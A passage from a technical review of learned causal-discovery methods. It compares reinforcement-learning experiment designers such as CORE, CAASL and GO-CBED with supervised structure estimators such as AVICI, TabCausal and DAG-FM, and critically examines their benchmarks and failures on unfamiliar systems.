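Noise did little harm to an agent trained without it. With interventions of 20, this agent averaged 0.6 errors on noisy four-variable systems and 1.2 on noisy five-variable ones, while an agent trained on noisy systems averaged 0.7 and 1.2. This is an easy form of transfer, because an intervention of 20 is large compared with the noise and the variables without causes are still exactly 0.

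The linear agents mostly failed on interaction systems. With four and five variables, they scored about the same as the empty graph or worse. The experiments were still informative, because an intervention on X changes only the variables that X affects, whatever the mechanisms. The crude rule of drawing an arrow from X to everything that changes would therefore work about as well as before. The agents had evidently learned something that depended more on the sizes of the readings in linear systems.

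Those sizes are very different in interaction systems. Sauter and colleagues don't explain what happens when a variable has only one cause, but their results suggest that the program squares that cause's value. If the product always needed two different causes, it would be nonzero in only the six of the 25 three-variable graphs that have three arrows. In the rest, there would be no second cause, or at least one of the two causes would still be 0. Those six graphs alone could hardly have raised the average error from 0.2 to 2.2.

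If the program squares a single cause, then for X → Y with a weight of 1, do(X = 5) raises Y to 5 + 25 = 30 instead of 5, and do(X = 20) raises it to 420 instead of 20. This would also explain why agents that used 20 generally did worse on interaction systems than agents that used 5, since the larger value moves the readings much further from any in the agent's training.

### Why training on interactions failed

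Training directly on interaction systems worked only with three variables, where the agent averaged 1.0 errors, compared with 1.8 for the empty graph. The agent did slightly worse than the empty graph with four variables, averaging 4.0 errors, and much worse with five, averaging 7.9. An agent that never drew an arrow would have earned more reward on the four- and five-variable test systems.

The four-variable agent scored 4.1 on linear systems, 4.1 on noisy ones and 4.0 on interaction systems. The five-variable agent scored 7.9, 7.8 and 7.9 respectively. These uniform scores suggest that both agents drew much the same arrows regardless of the data.

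Sauter and colleagues believe that better settings and more training would solve the problem. Large values may be part of the cause. In a chain of squared effects with weights of 1, do(X = 5) gives values of 30, 930 and 865,830 for the next three variables. A network can be very hard to train on such numbers if they aren't rescaled, and the largest appear only with four or more variables. However, Dasgupta and colleagues' agent did learn on quadratic systems, where values can also grow quickly, though its task was easier because it only had to pick a variable.

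On three variables, the agent trained on interactions did slightly better on linear systems (0.8) than on its own type (1.0). Sauter and colleagues attribute this to interaction data including linear data as a special case, and suggest that training on broader types of mechanism would make the procedure more widely useful. That is plausible, but this result is weak evidence for it. The product term always has a weight of 1, so the agent didn't train on systems in which the term was absent for every variable. It also did worse on linear systems than most of the agents trained on them. The obvious test would be to train an agent on a mixture of types, but none of the five was trained that way.

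For now, anyone who wants to use CORE on a real system has to guess that system's mechanisms before training. A wrong guess can be hard to detect, because the frozen policy does not flag readings unlike those it was trained on.

### Work since CORE

As of late 2026, no independent team appears to have replicated the MCD or CORE results, and neither method has an obvious direct successor. The retrained MCD comes closest to a replication, but two of MCD's developers were on the team that retrained it.

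*Causal Process Models* is one of the few later papers to use reinforcement learning to draw causal graphs, but it addresses a different problem. Its graphs show which objects in a scene are affecting each other at a given moment, so arrows appear and disappear as objects collide. One agent chooses pairs of objects that interact, and a second decides which of the two the force affects. The agents train on a learned reward that favours graphs that predict the next scene accurately, so training doesn't require the true graph.

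The tests used a simulated world in which heavier objects can push lighter ones. The researchers trained the model to predict one step ahead, then tested it over five and ten steps, with different numbers of objects and colours it had not seen. It broadly outperformed the other models. But the same rule about weight applied in training and testing, and the researchers held out no causal graphs. The results therefore show that the model could apply a familiar rule to new scenes, but they don't show whether it could discover a new causal structure.

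The comparison between the model's arrows and the true interactions covered only scenes with three objects and used two training runs. The model found about 40% of the true arrows. When an interaction was taking place, 85% of the arrows the model drew ran from the heavier object to the lighter one. In these scenes, the intensity of an object's colour showed its weight, so the model could have learned the direction from colour alone.

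In a separate test, replacing the learned choice of arrows with random choices lowered the model's rate of correct predictions by 8.45 percentage points over ten steps. The difference was negligible over a single step.

*Curious Causality-Seeking Agents Learn Meta Causal World* (2025) also uses an agent that experiments, but rewards it for exploring states where the causal links are still uncertain, so that it can map how the links change across one environment. *DODO* (Gregorini, Boldrini and Valerio, 2025) goes back to a procedure written by people. Its agent has much the same task as CORE's, with a hidden causal graph and a limited number of interventions, but it uses statistical tests to decide which changes are real. It often recovered the graph without error, and it did better than methods that use only observational data unless it was allowed very few interventions.

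Researchers have tested transfer more broadly in models that learn from fixed datasets with known graphs instead of from rewards. *DAG-FM* (2026), for example, separately tests unfamiliar types of graph, mechanism and noise, and reports better results than similar models in every test.

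## Learning only which experiment to run next

A CORE agent has to learn both which experiments to run and how to turn their results into a graph. In the five-variable episode described earlier, it ran the right experiments but missed an arrow. Some researchers therefore train a policy only to choose interventions, and leave the graph to a separate structure estimator. The policy then has less to learn, and users can later analyse the same data with a different estimator. But if the estimator also supplies the training reward, its mistakes affect which experiments the policy learns to run.

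### Choosing from a partly oriented graph

In *Active Learning of Causal Structures with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Amirinezhad, Salehkaleybar and Hashemi (2020) trained a policy whose input is a partly oriented graph representing a Markov equivalence class, with no measurements. An edge is directed if it has the same direction in every graph in the class, and undirected otherwise. When the policy picks a variable, the program reveals the true direction of every edge that touches it, as a perfect experiment would.

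Fixed rules then orient more edges. If A → B is known, B–C is undirected, and A and C are unconnected, the second edge must be B → C, because C → B would make B a collider and observation has already ruled out further colliders, as in PC. If A → B → C is known and A–C is undirected, that edge must be A → C to avoid a cycle. The program removes the edges whose directions are now known and gives the rest to the policy for its next choice.

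Take the undirected graph A–B–C–D–E. Its class contains five graphs, because any of the five variables can be the starting point, with all arrows leading away from it. If the five are equally likely, the first intervention has these results:

| Intervention on | Edges oriented, on average | Edges left undirected, worst case | Information gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| A or E | 1.6 | 3 | 0.72 bits |
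| B or D | 2.8 | 2 | 1.37 bits |
| C | 3.2 | 1 | 1.52 bits |

Each column reflects the aim of a hand-designed selection rule. The average rule maximises the expected number of oriented edges, the minimax rule guards against the worst outcome, and the entropy rule is meant to shrink the class as much as possible. All three would select C here. These rules can be very slow on large graphs because a class may contain an enormous number of graphs.

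The learned policy replaces these calculations with a graph neural network. Each variable v starts with the same vector of ones, w, and each layer computes a new vector for it:

h_v = ReLU(θ₁w + θ₂ Σ h_u)

The sum runs over the previous layer's vectors for v's neighbours, and ReLU sets negative numbers to 0. Training adjusts θ₁ and θ₂. After several layers, a variable's vector reflects the shape of the graph around it. A second network combines this vector with the sum of all the vectors and outputs a score for intervening on that variable. Both networks use the same weights for every variable, so the policy can handle graphs of any size.

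Training uses Q-learning, as in CORE, and the reward for each intervention is the number of edges it orients. Training favors good choices because steps are limited and discounting makes early rewards count for more. If every episode ran until all edges had a direction, the undiscounted total would be the same for every policy.

Amirinezhad and colleagues trained the policy on graphs with 20 and 25 variables and tested it on graphs with 15 to 70. They generated graphs in which observation alone orients no edges. They gave each method five interventions and compared the share of edges it oriented, rather than counting the interventions needed to recover a whole graph, the number that theorems in this field usually bound. On the densest graphs, where edges connected 30% of the pairs of variables, the learned policy was always ahead after one or two interventions. On sparse graphs it was behind,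 although the gap narrowed as the graphs grew.

The difference in speed was much larger. These are the average times, in seconds, for choosing five interventions on the densest graphs:

| Variables | Learned policy | Average rule | Minimax rule | Entropy rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 18 | 27 |
| 20 | 0.07 | 0.31 | 255 | 383 |
| 25 | 0.12 | 0.84 | 1,193 | 4,998 |
| 50 | 0.62 | 472 | over 3 hours | over 3 hours |
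| 70 | 3.7 | 607 | over 3 hours | over 3 hours |

The average and minimax rules had an advantage in this comparison because they used several processor threads while the policy used one. But ten minutes is short compared with most laboratory experiments, so the average rule would often be fast enough. The policy was also competitive on most of five 100-gene networks based on known interactions in yeast and *E. coli*.

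In all these tests, the policy started from the correct equivalence class and every experimental result was correct. With real data, the fixed rules can turn one mistake into several. Suppose the arrows in the example above all lead from E to A, so that setting A changes nothing else. If B happens to shift at the same time and the experimenter concludes that A → B, the rules orient the other three edges to match, and all four arrows end up reversed.

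### How CAASL chooses experiments from data

CAASL, the method of Annadani and colleagues, works directly from noisy measurements. Its policy receives a table with one row per sample and one column per variable. Each cell contains the variable's value and a flag showing whether the policy set that value. In the main tests, the table starts with 50 samples from the undisturbed system, and each of ten experiments adds one more sample.

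The policy is a transformer that alternates between attention across the samples of each variable and attention across the variables in each sample. After the last layer, the network takes the maximum over all samples, which leaves a vector of 32 numbers for each variable. It uses these vectors to produce two numbers per variable, one that determines whether to intervene on the variable and one that gives the value to set. CAASL can therefore set several variables at once and choose their values, whereas CORE sets one variable to a fixed value.

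Unlike CORE, this design is built to treat all variables alike and to ignore the order of the samples. These symmetries let a single CAASL policy work on systems with different numbers of variables. They also mean that relabelled copies of a training graph would not test whether the policy generalises to new graphs. Such copies should be very rare here, because there are about 4.2 × 10^18 causal graphs on ten variables and each has at most 3.6 million relabellings.

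The reward comes from AVICI, a pretrained network that estimates the probability of every possible arrow from a dataset. Let C(h) be the expected number of correct entries in the matrix of arrows, given the data h collected so far. The reward for an experiment is the improvement

r_t = C(h_t) − C(h_{t−1})

Suppose the true graph is X → Y and AVICI gives each direction a probability of 0.5. Of the matrix's four entries, the two on the diagonal are correct because no variable causes itself, and the other two are each correct with probability 0.5, so C is 3. If an experiment on X raises the probability of X → Y to 0.9 and lowers that of Y → X to 0.1, C rises to 3.8 and the policy receives a reward of 0.8. If an experiment lowers C, the policy gets a negative reward. As in CORE, the intermediate values cancel when the rewards are summed without discounting, so the total reward depends only on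 the first and last estimates.

As with CORE, training requires the true graph, so it takes place in a simulator. Annadani and colleagues use REDQ, a variant of soft actor-critic that trains several critics at once to learn more from each simulated experiment. Soft actor-critic is a reinforcement learning method that rewards some randomness in the policy, learns from stored experience, and needs only the value of the reward, not its gradient. AVICI's weights stay fixed during training.

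After training, the policy chooses each experiment with one pass through its network, without using AVICI. Only the final step, inferring the graph, requires a structure estimator. Annadani and colleagues therefore describe CAASL as a method for designing interventions, not as a new way to infer causal structure.

### Information gain as a reward

The standard way to value an experiment is by its expected information gain, the average amount by which its result will reduce uncertainty about the quantity of interest. In the chain example, five equally likely graphs represent 2.32 bits of uncertainty, and an experiment on C removes 1.52 of them on average. For a policy that runs T experiments to learn a graph G, the expected gain is

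E[log p(G | h_T)] − E[log p(G)]

Here p(G | h_T) is the probability of the true graph given all the data. The second term doesn't depend on the policy, so the best policy maximizes the first term.

Calculating p(G | h_T) exactly is usually impractical, but an estimator such as AVICI can approximate it with q(G | h_T). On average, log q is never higher than log p, so replacing log p with log q gives a lower bound on the information gain. Raising this bound increases the minimum information that the policy gains on average.

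Annadani and colleagues reward correct entries instead of log q because this worked better in practice. Log q penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily. If the estimator gives a true arrow a probability of 0.5, the penalty is 0.69 under log q and 0.5 under the entry count. If the probability is 0.01, the penalty is 4.6 under log q but only 0.99 under the entry count, so a single bad estimate can't dominate the entry count.

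The entry count also avoids a problem with how AVICI represents uncertainty. AVICI treats the arrows as independent, so if an arrow between X and Y is equally likely to point either way, a quarter of the graphs drawn from its estimate contain both X → Y and Y → X, and another quarter contain neither. This makes log q too low even when each arrow has the right probability. The average number of correct entries is unaffected because it depends only on each arrow's individual probability.

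### The ten-variable test

Annadani and colleagues tested CAASL on 100 new ten-variable systems with linear mechanisms and Gaussian noise. They scaled the weights so that each variable had a variance close to 1, which removes the clue that Reisach and colleagues identified. After ten experiments, CAASL's data led to about 76 correct entries out of 100, compared with about 72 for random interventions.

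How good these scores are depends on how many arrows the graphs contain. The researchers specify an average of three incoming arrows per variable, which makes about 30 arrows among the 45 pairs of variables. An empty graph would therefore get about 70 entries right, including the ten on the diagonal. (If they meant three connections per variable in total, there would be only 15 arrows, and the empty graph would score 85, well above CAASL.) If a reversed arrow counts as two errors, the SHD is about 30 for the empty graph, 28 for random interventions and 24 for CAASL. CAASL therefore makes about a fifth fewer errors than the empty graph.

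However, the empty graph is a demanding comparison here, because the 72 and 76 are averages over graphs drawn at random from AVICI's probabilities. An estimator that knew only how common arrows are would give each of the 90 possible arrows a probability of one third. Graphs drawn from those probabilities would average

10 + 30 × 1/3 + 60 × 2/3 = 60

correct entries, ten fewer than the empty graph. Drawing every arrow with a probability above one half would usually give a better graph than sampling does. For an arrow whose true probability is 0.7, a sampled entry is correct 58% of the time, while always drawing the arrow is correct 70% of the time. A single graph chosen in this way would probably have scored above 76.

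CAASL also beat two hand-designed methods, DiffCBED and SS Finite. Both need a formula for the likelihood of the data and an approximate set of plausible graphs at each step. The researchers obtained these graphs by running GIES, a version of GES that accepts interventional data, on resampled data. Each method therefore needed 1,000 rounds of inference for 100 systems with ten experiments each, while CAASL needed none.

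This comparison probably favours CAASL, because AVICI scored the data from every method. CAASL was trained to collect data from which AVICI could infer the causal graph accurately, while the two competing methods chose experiments to reduce uncertainty in GIES's estimates. Scoring all the data with a third estimator would have shown how much of the advantage was specific to AVICI.

The comparison with random interventions also does not show how far CAASL adapts to its results. Annadani and colleagues show one episode on a three-variable system, run by a policy trained on two variables. The policy mostly set variables that affected others, and after it had set the one variable with no effects, it never chose that variable again. This looks like adaptation, but a single episode can't show it reliably, and they did not compare CAASL with a policy that follows a fixed schedule. Cooper (2026)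 does test *Active Causal Experimentalist (ACE)*, which learns from pairwise comparisons of interventions, against a baseline that rotates through the variables.

### Unfamiliar systems and larger graphs

The researchers then changed the test systems without retraining the policy:

| Change from training | Result |
|---|---|
| scale-free graphs, in which a few variables have many connections | clearly better than random |
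| scale-free graphs, and weights that average 0.1 instead of 0 | clearly better than random |
| both changes, and Gumbel noise instead of Gaussian | clearly better than random |
| noise whose size depends on a variable's direct causes | better, but random came close |
| interventions that shift a variable instead of fixing it | better than random |

CAASL also outperformed DiffCBED and SS Finite wherever the researchers could run them. But most of these changes are mild, especially the change in weights, and the mechanisms are linear in every case. None of these tests is comparable to the move from linear mechanisms to interactions, where CORE failed.

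The policy trained on ten variables also did better than random, on average, on systems with up to 30, but its relative advantage shrank as the systems grew. The scoring measure may explain part of this decline. With 30 variables and about 90 arrows, an empty graph gets 810 of 900 entries right, so a perfect graph would score only 11% more. With ten variables, a perfect graph scores 43% more than an empty one.

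Annadani and colleagues trained a second policy on SERGIO, which simulates how genes regulate one another in single cells. SERGIO generates each gene's messenger RNA level using differential equations with random noise, then adds measurement errors like those of real sequencing equipment. About 74% of the readings are missing and are recorded as zeros, so a gene silenced by a knockout can look the same as one the equipment missed. The policy could intervene only by knocking out genes, which sets their activity to zero, so it did not choose intervention values.

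On new ten-gene systems, CAASL scored higher than a random policy after five experiments. It also did better than random when the researchers switched to scale-free graphs, raised the share of missing readings to 85%, or made knockouts unreliable. In the first two cases, its scores fell at first and only later passed those of the random policy. When knockdowns, which halve a gene's activity, replaced knockouts, the random policy did nearly as well as CAASL.

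With more than ten genes, CAASL performed only as well as random interventions. Annadani and colleagues suspect that the symmetries in the network matter less when so much of the data is missing. The policy can run on larger systems only because of these symmetries, but this result shows that it may not be useful on them.

### Training a policy for one causal question

Researchers often don't need the whole graph. A drug developer may only want to know how blocking one protein affects a disease marker, and experiments elsewhere in the network may not help answer that. *Goal-Oriented Sequential Bayesian Experimental Design for Causal Learning* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) introduces GO-CBED, which trains a policy to answer a chosen causal question.

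The user specifies a quantity z, such as the values of X₅ and X₆ under do(X₃ = 10), or the whole graph. Training then maximises

E[log q(z | h_T)]

which is the lower bound from the previous section, with z in place of the graph and without the constant term. If z is an effect, q is a network that outputs a full probability distribution. The distribution needs to be flexible because different graphs may predict quite different effects. If z is the graph, q gives a separate probability for each arrow, as AVICI does.

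GO-CBED trains the policy and the estimator together, using gradients. Because the simulator is differentiable, the program can calculate how a small change to any weight in the policy would affect the interventions, the resulting data and the objective. Choosing which variable to set is a discrete decision with no gradient, so during training the program uses an approximation called Gumbel-softmax, which blends the options smoothly. CAASL instead uses reinforcement learning, which finds the choices that raise the reward through many trials. For ten variables, GO-CBED took about seven hours on one graphics processor, while each CAASL model took 216 processor-hours on different hardware.

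On a six-variable system whose graph was already known, Zhang and colleagues compared this policy with one trained to learn all the weights. The second policy learned more about the weights but much less about the effects of do(X₃ = 10). On ten-variable systems with unknown graphs and nonlinear mechanisms, policies trained for a particular effect predicted it better than policies trained to find the graph or ones that intervened at random. The results were similar on most simulated gene networks, including ones from SERGIO, but on one *E. coli* network random interventions did nearly as well.

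These tests leave out the simplest plan for an experimenter who can perform the intervention in question, which is to perform it repeatedly and record the results. To learn how do(X₃ = 10) affects X₅ and X₆, for example, they could keep setting X₃ to 10 and measure both. GO-CBED can choose values between −10 and 10, so this plan was available in its tests, and its policy may have partly learned to follow it. In the six-variable example, the policy's main targets were X₃ and X₂. Such a policy would be more useful when the intervention in question is too dangerous or expensive to try, but these policies were trained with every variable available for intervention.

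Zhang and colleagues also set z to the whole graph and compared GO-CBED with CAASL, DiffCBED, random interventions and Soft-CBED, which plans one step at a time. GO-CBED was the most accurate on linear systems with 30 variables and 15 rounds of experiments, but its lead was smaller with nonlinear mechanisms.

### When the estimator is wrong

CAASL's reward depends on how closely AVICI's estimate matches the true graph, so a confident but wrong estimate does not earn a high reward. However, the policy can still learn to avoid good experiments if AVICI handles their data poorly. Suppose that do(X = 20) would reveal the direction of an arrow, but AVICI was trained only on values up to 5 and gives erratic estimates for larger ones. The experiment then earns little or no reward, and the policy learns to choose a less informative one that AVICI can interpret.

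GO-CBED has a similar weakness, even though its objective is a lower bound on the information a policy collects. The gap between the bound and the true value depends on how well the estimator fits the data, and may differ between policies. If one policy gathers 3 bits but the estimator captures only 1.5, and another gathers 2 bits but the estimator captures 1.7, the second will score higher in training. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully rule this out. In a small test with a fixed graph and a single experiment, their estimator did identify the best intervention, and it needed far fewer samples than a standard method.

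The estimator can matter as much as the choice of experiments. In their main comparison, Zhang and colleagues trained a new estimator for each policy so that any differences in the results would come only from the experiments. They also ran the earlier methods with the estimators from the original papers, and found that random interventions with a newly trained estimator were competitive with those methods' designed experiments. A research group with a fixed budget might therefore gain more from a better estimator than from a better policy.

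Results on 50-variable linear systems show how a weak estimator can hide how useful the experiments are. In the table, F1 combines the share of drawn arrows that are correct with the share of true arrows found, and a perfect score is 1. AUROC is the probability that the estimator ranks a true arrow above a false one, and random guessing scores 0.5.

| Graphs | Policy | Expected errors (SHD) | F1 | AUROC |
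|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scale-free | CAASL | 227.6 | 0.29 | 0.93 |
| Scale-free | Random | 201.1 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| Scale-free | GO-CBED | 179.1 | 0.71 | 0.82 |
| Uniformly random | CAASL | 350.1 | 0.13 | 0.73 |
| Uniformly random | Random | 357.8 | 0.24 | 0.57 |
| Uniformly random | GO-CBED | 351.1 | 0.25 | 0.57 |

With CAASL, the estimator ranked the arrows best but had the lowest F1, well below its F1 with random interventions. Most likely, its probabilities were in roughly the right order but on the wrong scale, so a fixed cutoff selected the wrong number of arrows. That would be a fault of the estimator, not of the experiments. The error counts are also high in absolute terms. On the scale-free graphs, GO-CBED makes fewer errors than an empty graph would only if the true graphs average more than 179 arrows, or about 3.6 per variable.

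Once the policy is in use, nobody knows the true graph, so rewards can't be used to detect when the estimator has failed. The estimator's confidence is not a reliable guide either, because it can be high for an arrow that the experiments have not established. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) points out that a lack of remaining disagreement about an effect in a learned estimator is a property of the approximation, not of the set of causal models that still fit the data.

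Zhang and colleagues tested GO-CBED on systems unlike those in training, and it still outperformed random interventions. In one test, the graphs had half as many arrows as those in training. In another, the noise variance differed between systems instead of staying at 0.1, but this was a small change because the new variances averaged 0.11 and were mostly close to that. Zhang and colleagues say that a large mismatch between training and test systems remains a limitation.

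Some methods rely on the estimator during the experiments as well. Guo, Huang and colleagues (2026) note in *Constrained Bayesian Experimental Design via Online Planning* that a frozen policy adapts poorly if the budget, the costs or the permitted experiments change after training. Blocking forbidden choices can put the policy in situations that didn't occur in training. They developed their method, COPEx, for experiments in general, not specifically for causal graphs. COPEx adds planning at each step. It uses a learned estimator to simulate possible results, updates the estimate after each one, and searches several experiments ahead for the most informative sequence within the budget. This made experiments considerably more informative under such constraints. But a wrong estimator would distort the simulated results as well as the final answer.

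Keeping the estimator separate offers some protection, because the data remain usable if the estimator is wrong. A researcher who distrusts AVICI's graph can give CAASL's samples to DCDI or another hand-designed algorithm, whereas CORE's policy and graph come from the same training and share its weaknesses. In CAASL's tests, though, the whole dataset was 50 observations and ten single-sample experiments, which is very little for an algorithm that has to learn from that data alone.

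## Training the procedure by supervision or imitation instead

The training program rewards an MCD or CORE agent by comparing the agent's graph with the true graph, which the program has before the episode begins. It could instead use the true graph as a label and train the network to predict it from the data, which is supervised learning. Models trained this way now run on hundreds of variables, while CORE's largest test had ten, which raises the question of what reinforcement learning adds.

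### Labels compared with rewards

Suppose the true graph contains X → Y, but the network gives this arrow a probability of only 0.01. A policy that samples arrows from the network's probabilities and earns +1 for each true one will include X → Y in about one episode out of a hundred, and will learn nothing about it in the others. In supervised training, the arrow is labelled as present, so the network incurs a loss of −log 0.01 ≈ 4.6 every time.

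A label corrects the network much more strongly than a reward does when the arrow's probability, p, is low. A logistic function computes p from the network's raw output, so the average reward rises with the raw output at a rate of p(1 − p), while log p, which supervised training maximizes, rises at a rate of 1 − p. At p = 0.01, these rates are 0.0099 and 0.99, a hundredfold difference.

With ten variables, a label also gives the right answer for all 90 possible arrows at once, whereas a CORE agent gets feedback on at most one arrow per step. Reinforcement learning is therefore a poor way to train an agent to draw the graph when labels are available.

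### How AVICI turns a dataset into a graph

AVICI, which supplies CAASL's rewards, is a supervised model. Lorch, Sussex and colleagues (2022), in *Amortized Inference for Causal Structure Learning*, trained it on simulated systems with 2 to 50 variables. For each system, a program draws a causal graph G, chooses the mechanisms and noise, and generates a dataset D of 200 samples. Half of the datasets include 50 samples taken under interventions. Training then maximises

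E[log q(G | D)]

where q(G | D) is the probability that the network gives to the true graph. CAASL's designers started from the same quantity, but they kept q fixed and trained the policy instead.

AVICI gives each possible arrow its own probability. To compute q for a graph, it multiplies the probabilities of the arrows in the graph by one minus the probability of each absent arrow. If the true graph is X → Y and the network gives 0.9 to X → Y and 0.2 to Y → X, then q is 0.9 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.72.

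The network processes the data much as CAASL's policy does. Its input is a table of values with flags that mark interventions. Each of its eight layers applies attention across the variables and then across the samples. After the last layer, the network takes the maximum over the samples, which leaves one vector per variable. It converts each vector into two, uᵢ for the variable's role as a cause and vᵢ for its role as an effect. The probability of an arrow from i to j is a logistic function of τ uᵢ·vⱼ + b, with τ and b learned in training. Since uᵢ·vⱼ and uⱼ·vᵢ usually differ, the network can give the two directions different probabilities.

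An extra penalty discourages cycles in the two models for acyclic systems. In Lorch and colleagues' tests, those models never produced a graph with a cycle, although the design does not rule cycles out.

Both kinds of attention mattered. On familiar nonlinear systems, the full network scored 0.97 out of 1 for the area under its precision-recall curve, which measures how well it ranks the arrows. When the researchers removed either kind of attention, the score fell to 0.55 or less. Replacing the last step with RL-BIC's arrow-scoring formula made no significant difference. The two methods differ mainly in their training, with RL-BIC learning from the rewards on one dataset and AVICI from labels on a great many datasets.

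CSIvA, by Ke and colleagues, is a closely related method that also learns from simulated datasets with known graphs. As *DAG-FM* notes, it predicts arrows one after another. A later prediction can then depend on earlier ones, which AVICI's independent probabilities don't allow.

### AVICI on unfamiliar systems

Lorch and colleagues trained one model on linear systems, one on smooth nonlinear systems and one on gene networks from the SERGIO simulator. They tested each model on the same broad class of system it was trained on, but changed the types of graph, the ranges of the mechanisms' parameters and the noise. The table gives F1 scores for 30 variables and 1,000 samples. In the tests with interventions, half the samples came from experiments.

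| Test systems | AVICI | Best hand-designed algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, observation only | 0.67 | 0.55 (GES) |
| Linear, with interventions | 0.82 | 0.74 (GIES) |
| Nonlinear, observation only | 0.62 | 0.48 (GraN-DAG) |
| Nonlinear, with interventions | 0.71 | 0.41 (DCDI) |
| Gene networks, observation only | 0.00 | 0.08 (DAG-GNN) |
| Gene networks, with interventions | 0.34 | 0.09 (GIES) |

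The comparison was generous to the hand-designed algorithms, because the researchers tuned those algorithms' main settings for each class of system and counted an undirected edge as correct wherever a true arrow existed. On gene networks, AVICI ranked the arrows better than chance, so its score of 0.00 probably means that few or no arrows passed the cutoff of one half.

AVICI did better than the alternatives, but it was still much less accurate on unfamiliar systems. On nonlinear systems with interventions, its precision-recall score fell from 0.97 to 0.65.

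### Broader training data

*TabCausal* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a network much like AVICI's but changes the systems it trains on. These have up to 100 variables and include neural networks, polynomials, thresholds, multiplicative noise and several kinds of heavy-tailed noise. Training took about 20 days on two consumer graphics cards. The full model had an average F1 of 0.88, compared with 0.66 for an otherwise identical model trained on a narrower range of mostly linear and smooth nonlinear systems.

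That test partly measures whether the model was trained on the same kind of system. One of the seven test families uses rapidly varying functions, and another multiplies each variable by random noise. The broad catalogue contains both, with the same parameter ranges as the test, and the narrow one contains neither. Li and colleagues therefore built a second test from types of graph, mechanism and noise that were absent from the full model's training. TabCausal's F1 fell from 0.81 to 0.42 on observational data and from 0.95 to 0.60 with interventions. It lost most of its advantage over GES, which scored 0.41 on the same observational data, and GIES, which scored 0.58 with interventions.

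*DAG-FM* builds the graph one variable at a time. One network finds a variable that affects no others, and a second identifies its direct causes. The program then removes that variable and repeats both steps on the rest. The graph can't contain a cycle because the second network chooses each variable's causes only from those that remain. The first network also estimates which family of mechanisms produced each variable and sends the variable to a part of the network that specialises in that family. The model was trained on up to 100 variables and can run on 1,000 with a single 24-gigabyte graphics card, but it accepts only observational data.

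In *CDFM*, Qiao, Cai and colleagues (2026) also trained on systems with up to 100 variables. They added missing values, measurement errors and, in 15% of the training batches, hidden variables that affect several of the measured ones. A separate formula sets the cutoff for drawing an arrow in each graph.

In all three papers, the researchers test their models on systems from their own generators, and some also test models from the other papers. The table compares F1 scores on observational data with 1,000 samples.

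| Test systems | Variables | AVICI | TabCausal | Paper's own model, if different | Best hand-designed algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *TabCausal*, main test | 5 to 20 | 0.55 | 0.81 | | 0.72 (DAGMA) |
| *TabCausal*, held-out types | 5 to 20 | 0.38 | 0.42 | | 0.41 (GES) |
| *DAG-FM*, nonlinear with additive noise | 20 | 0.34 | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.52 (NoGAM) |
| *CDFM*, 15 types of mechanism | 10 to 100 | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.58 | 0.49 (PC) |

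Each new model does best on the systems its own developers generated. TabCausal scores twice as high on its own main test as on CDFM's, partly because CDFM's test uses larger graphs. PC, which dates from the 1990s, beats both AVICI and TabCausal on CDFM's test.

The cutoff also affects F1. On CDFM's test systems, TabCausal had a higher AUROC than PC (0.77 against 0.72) but a lower F1, so its ranking of the arrows was better than its final graphs suggest. Some of CDFM's advantage in F1 may therefore come from its adjustable cutoff. The scoring also put some hand-designed algorithms at a disadvantage. The tests for TabCausal and DAG-FM assigned directions to PC's undirected edges by column order, which is little better than guessing if that order is random.

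One of DAG-FM's comparisons probably contains a mistake. On linear systems with non-Gaussian noise, the hand-designed algorithm DirectLiNGAM put the variables in almost perfect causal order, better than DAG-FM did. Yet DirectLiNGAM's F1 on the same benchmark was 0.01, because only about 1% of the arrows it drew were correct. This would happen if the scoring program reversed the arrows. DirectLiNGAM was designed for these systems, so its score for the order is more believable.

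TabCausal's leads are smaller on real data. With interventions, it averaged an F1 of 0.42 on seven datasets, compared with 0.29 for GIES. On observational data from 13 datasets, TabCausal averaged 0.32 and GIES averaged 0.29.

### Learning the score and searching for the graph

Sypniewski, Olko and colleagues (2025), in *Amortized Causal Discovery with Prior-Fitted Networks*, leave only part of the work to a pretrained model. They keep the approach of GES and RL-BIC, which is to score candidate graphs and search for the best one, but use a pretrained network to compute the score:

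s(G, D) = Σᵢ log p(test values of i | training data, direct causes of i in G) − λ × (number of arrows)

TabPFN is a transformer that predicts one column of a table from others. For each variable, the program gives TabPFN only the columns that are direct causes of that variable in G, then checks how probable its predictions make the held-back values. TabPFN was already trained on synthetic tables, so it needs no further training on the new dataset.

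The usual alternative is to train a small neural network on each dataset, but its errors can make wrong graphs score better than the true one. Sypniewski and colleagues measured this on five-variable systems by scoring every possible graph. With 250 samples, an average of 55 graphs scored better than the true one when small networks computed the scores, compared with none when TabPFN did.

The search itself uses reinforcement learning because TabPFN's score has no usable gradient. It uses proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard method that limits how far each update can move the policy. As in RL-BIC, each episode draws one whole graph, and the search starts again for each dataset. Unlike RL-BIC, it can draw only acyclic graphs.

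Unlike fully learned models, this design guarantees that the best-scoring graph belongs to the true Markov equivalence class if the likelihood is correct and λ is small enough, regardless of what TabPFN was trained on. In practice, the method can still return a wrong graph, because TabPFN only approximates the likelihood and PPO may miss the best-scoring graph.

On ten-variable systems with about 20 arrows, the hybrid averaged 1.4 errors, DCDI 17.3 and PC 18.4, counting errors as differences between equivalence classes. An empty graph would have had about 20 errors, so DCDI and PC had found very little. On SERGIO data, though, the hybrid did no better than either of them, and on measurements from a physical test system it made 44 errors, compared with 38 for PC. Sypniewski and colleagues suspect that TabPFN's training data resembled their synthetic systems but not the SERGIO data or the physical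 system. Replacing the learned graph with a learned score doesn't remove the dependence on training data.

### Where a learned model gets its assumptions

When two causal systems produce identical observations, hand-designed algorithms must make assumptions about the mechanisms or the noise to choose between them. In 2015, Lopez-Paz and colleagues suggested that learning from examples would greatly reduce the need to state these assumptions explicitly.

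*Demystifying amortized causal discovery with transformers* (Montagna, Cairney-Leeming and colleagues, 2024) tested this idea with CSIvA on two-variable systems, where the answer is either X → Y or Y → X. Each network trained on 15,000 datasets of 1,500 observations, rescaled so that variance gave no clue to the answer. Most networks made few errors on new datasets from the same class of system. On a different class of mechanism, they were wrong about half the time, no better than guessing. With unfamiliar noise, the results were hard to predict.

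A more revealing experiment uses two systems with identical data. In the first, X causes Y:

Y = −X + N

Here X and N are independent and both follow a Gumbel distribution, a skewed bell curve. In the second, Y causes X:

X = log(1 + e^(−Y)) + M

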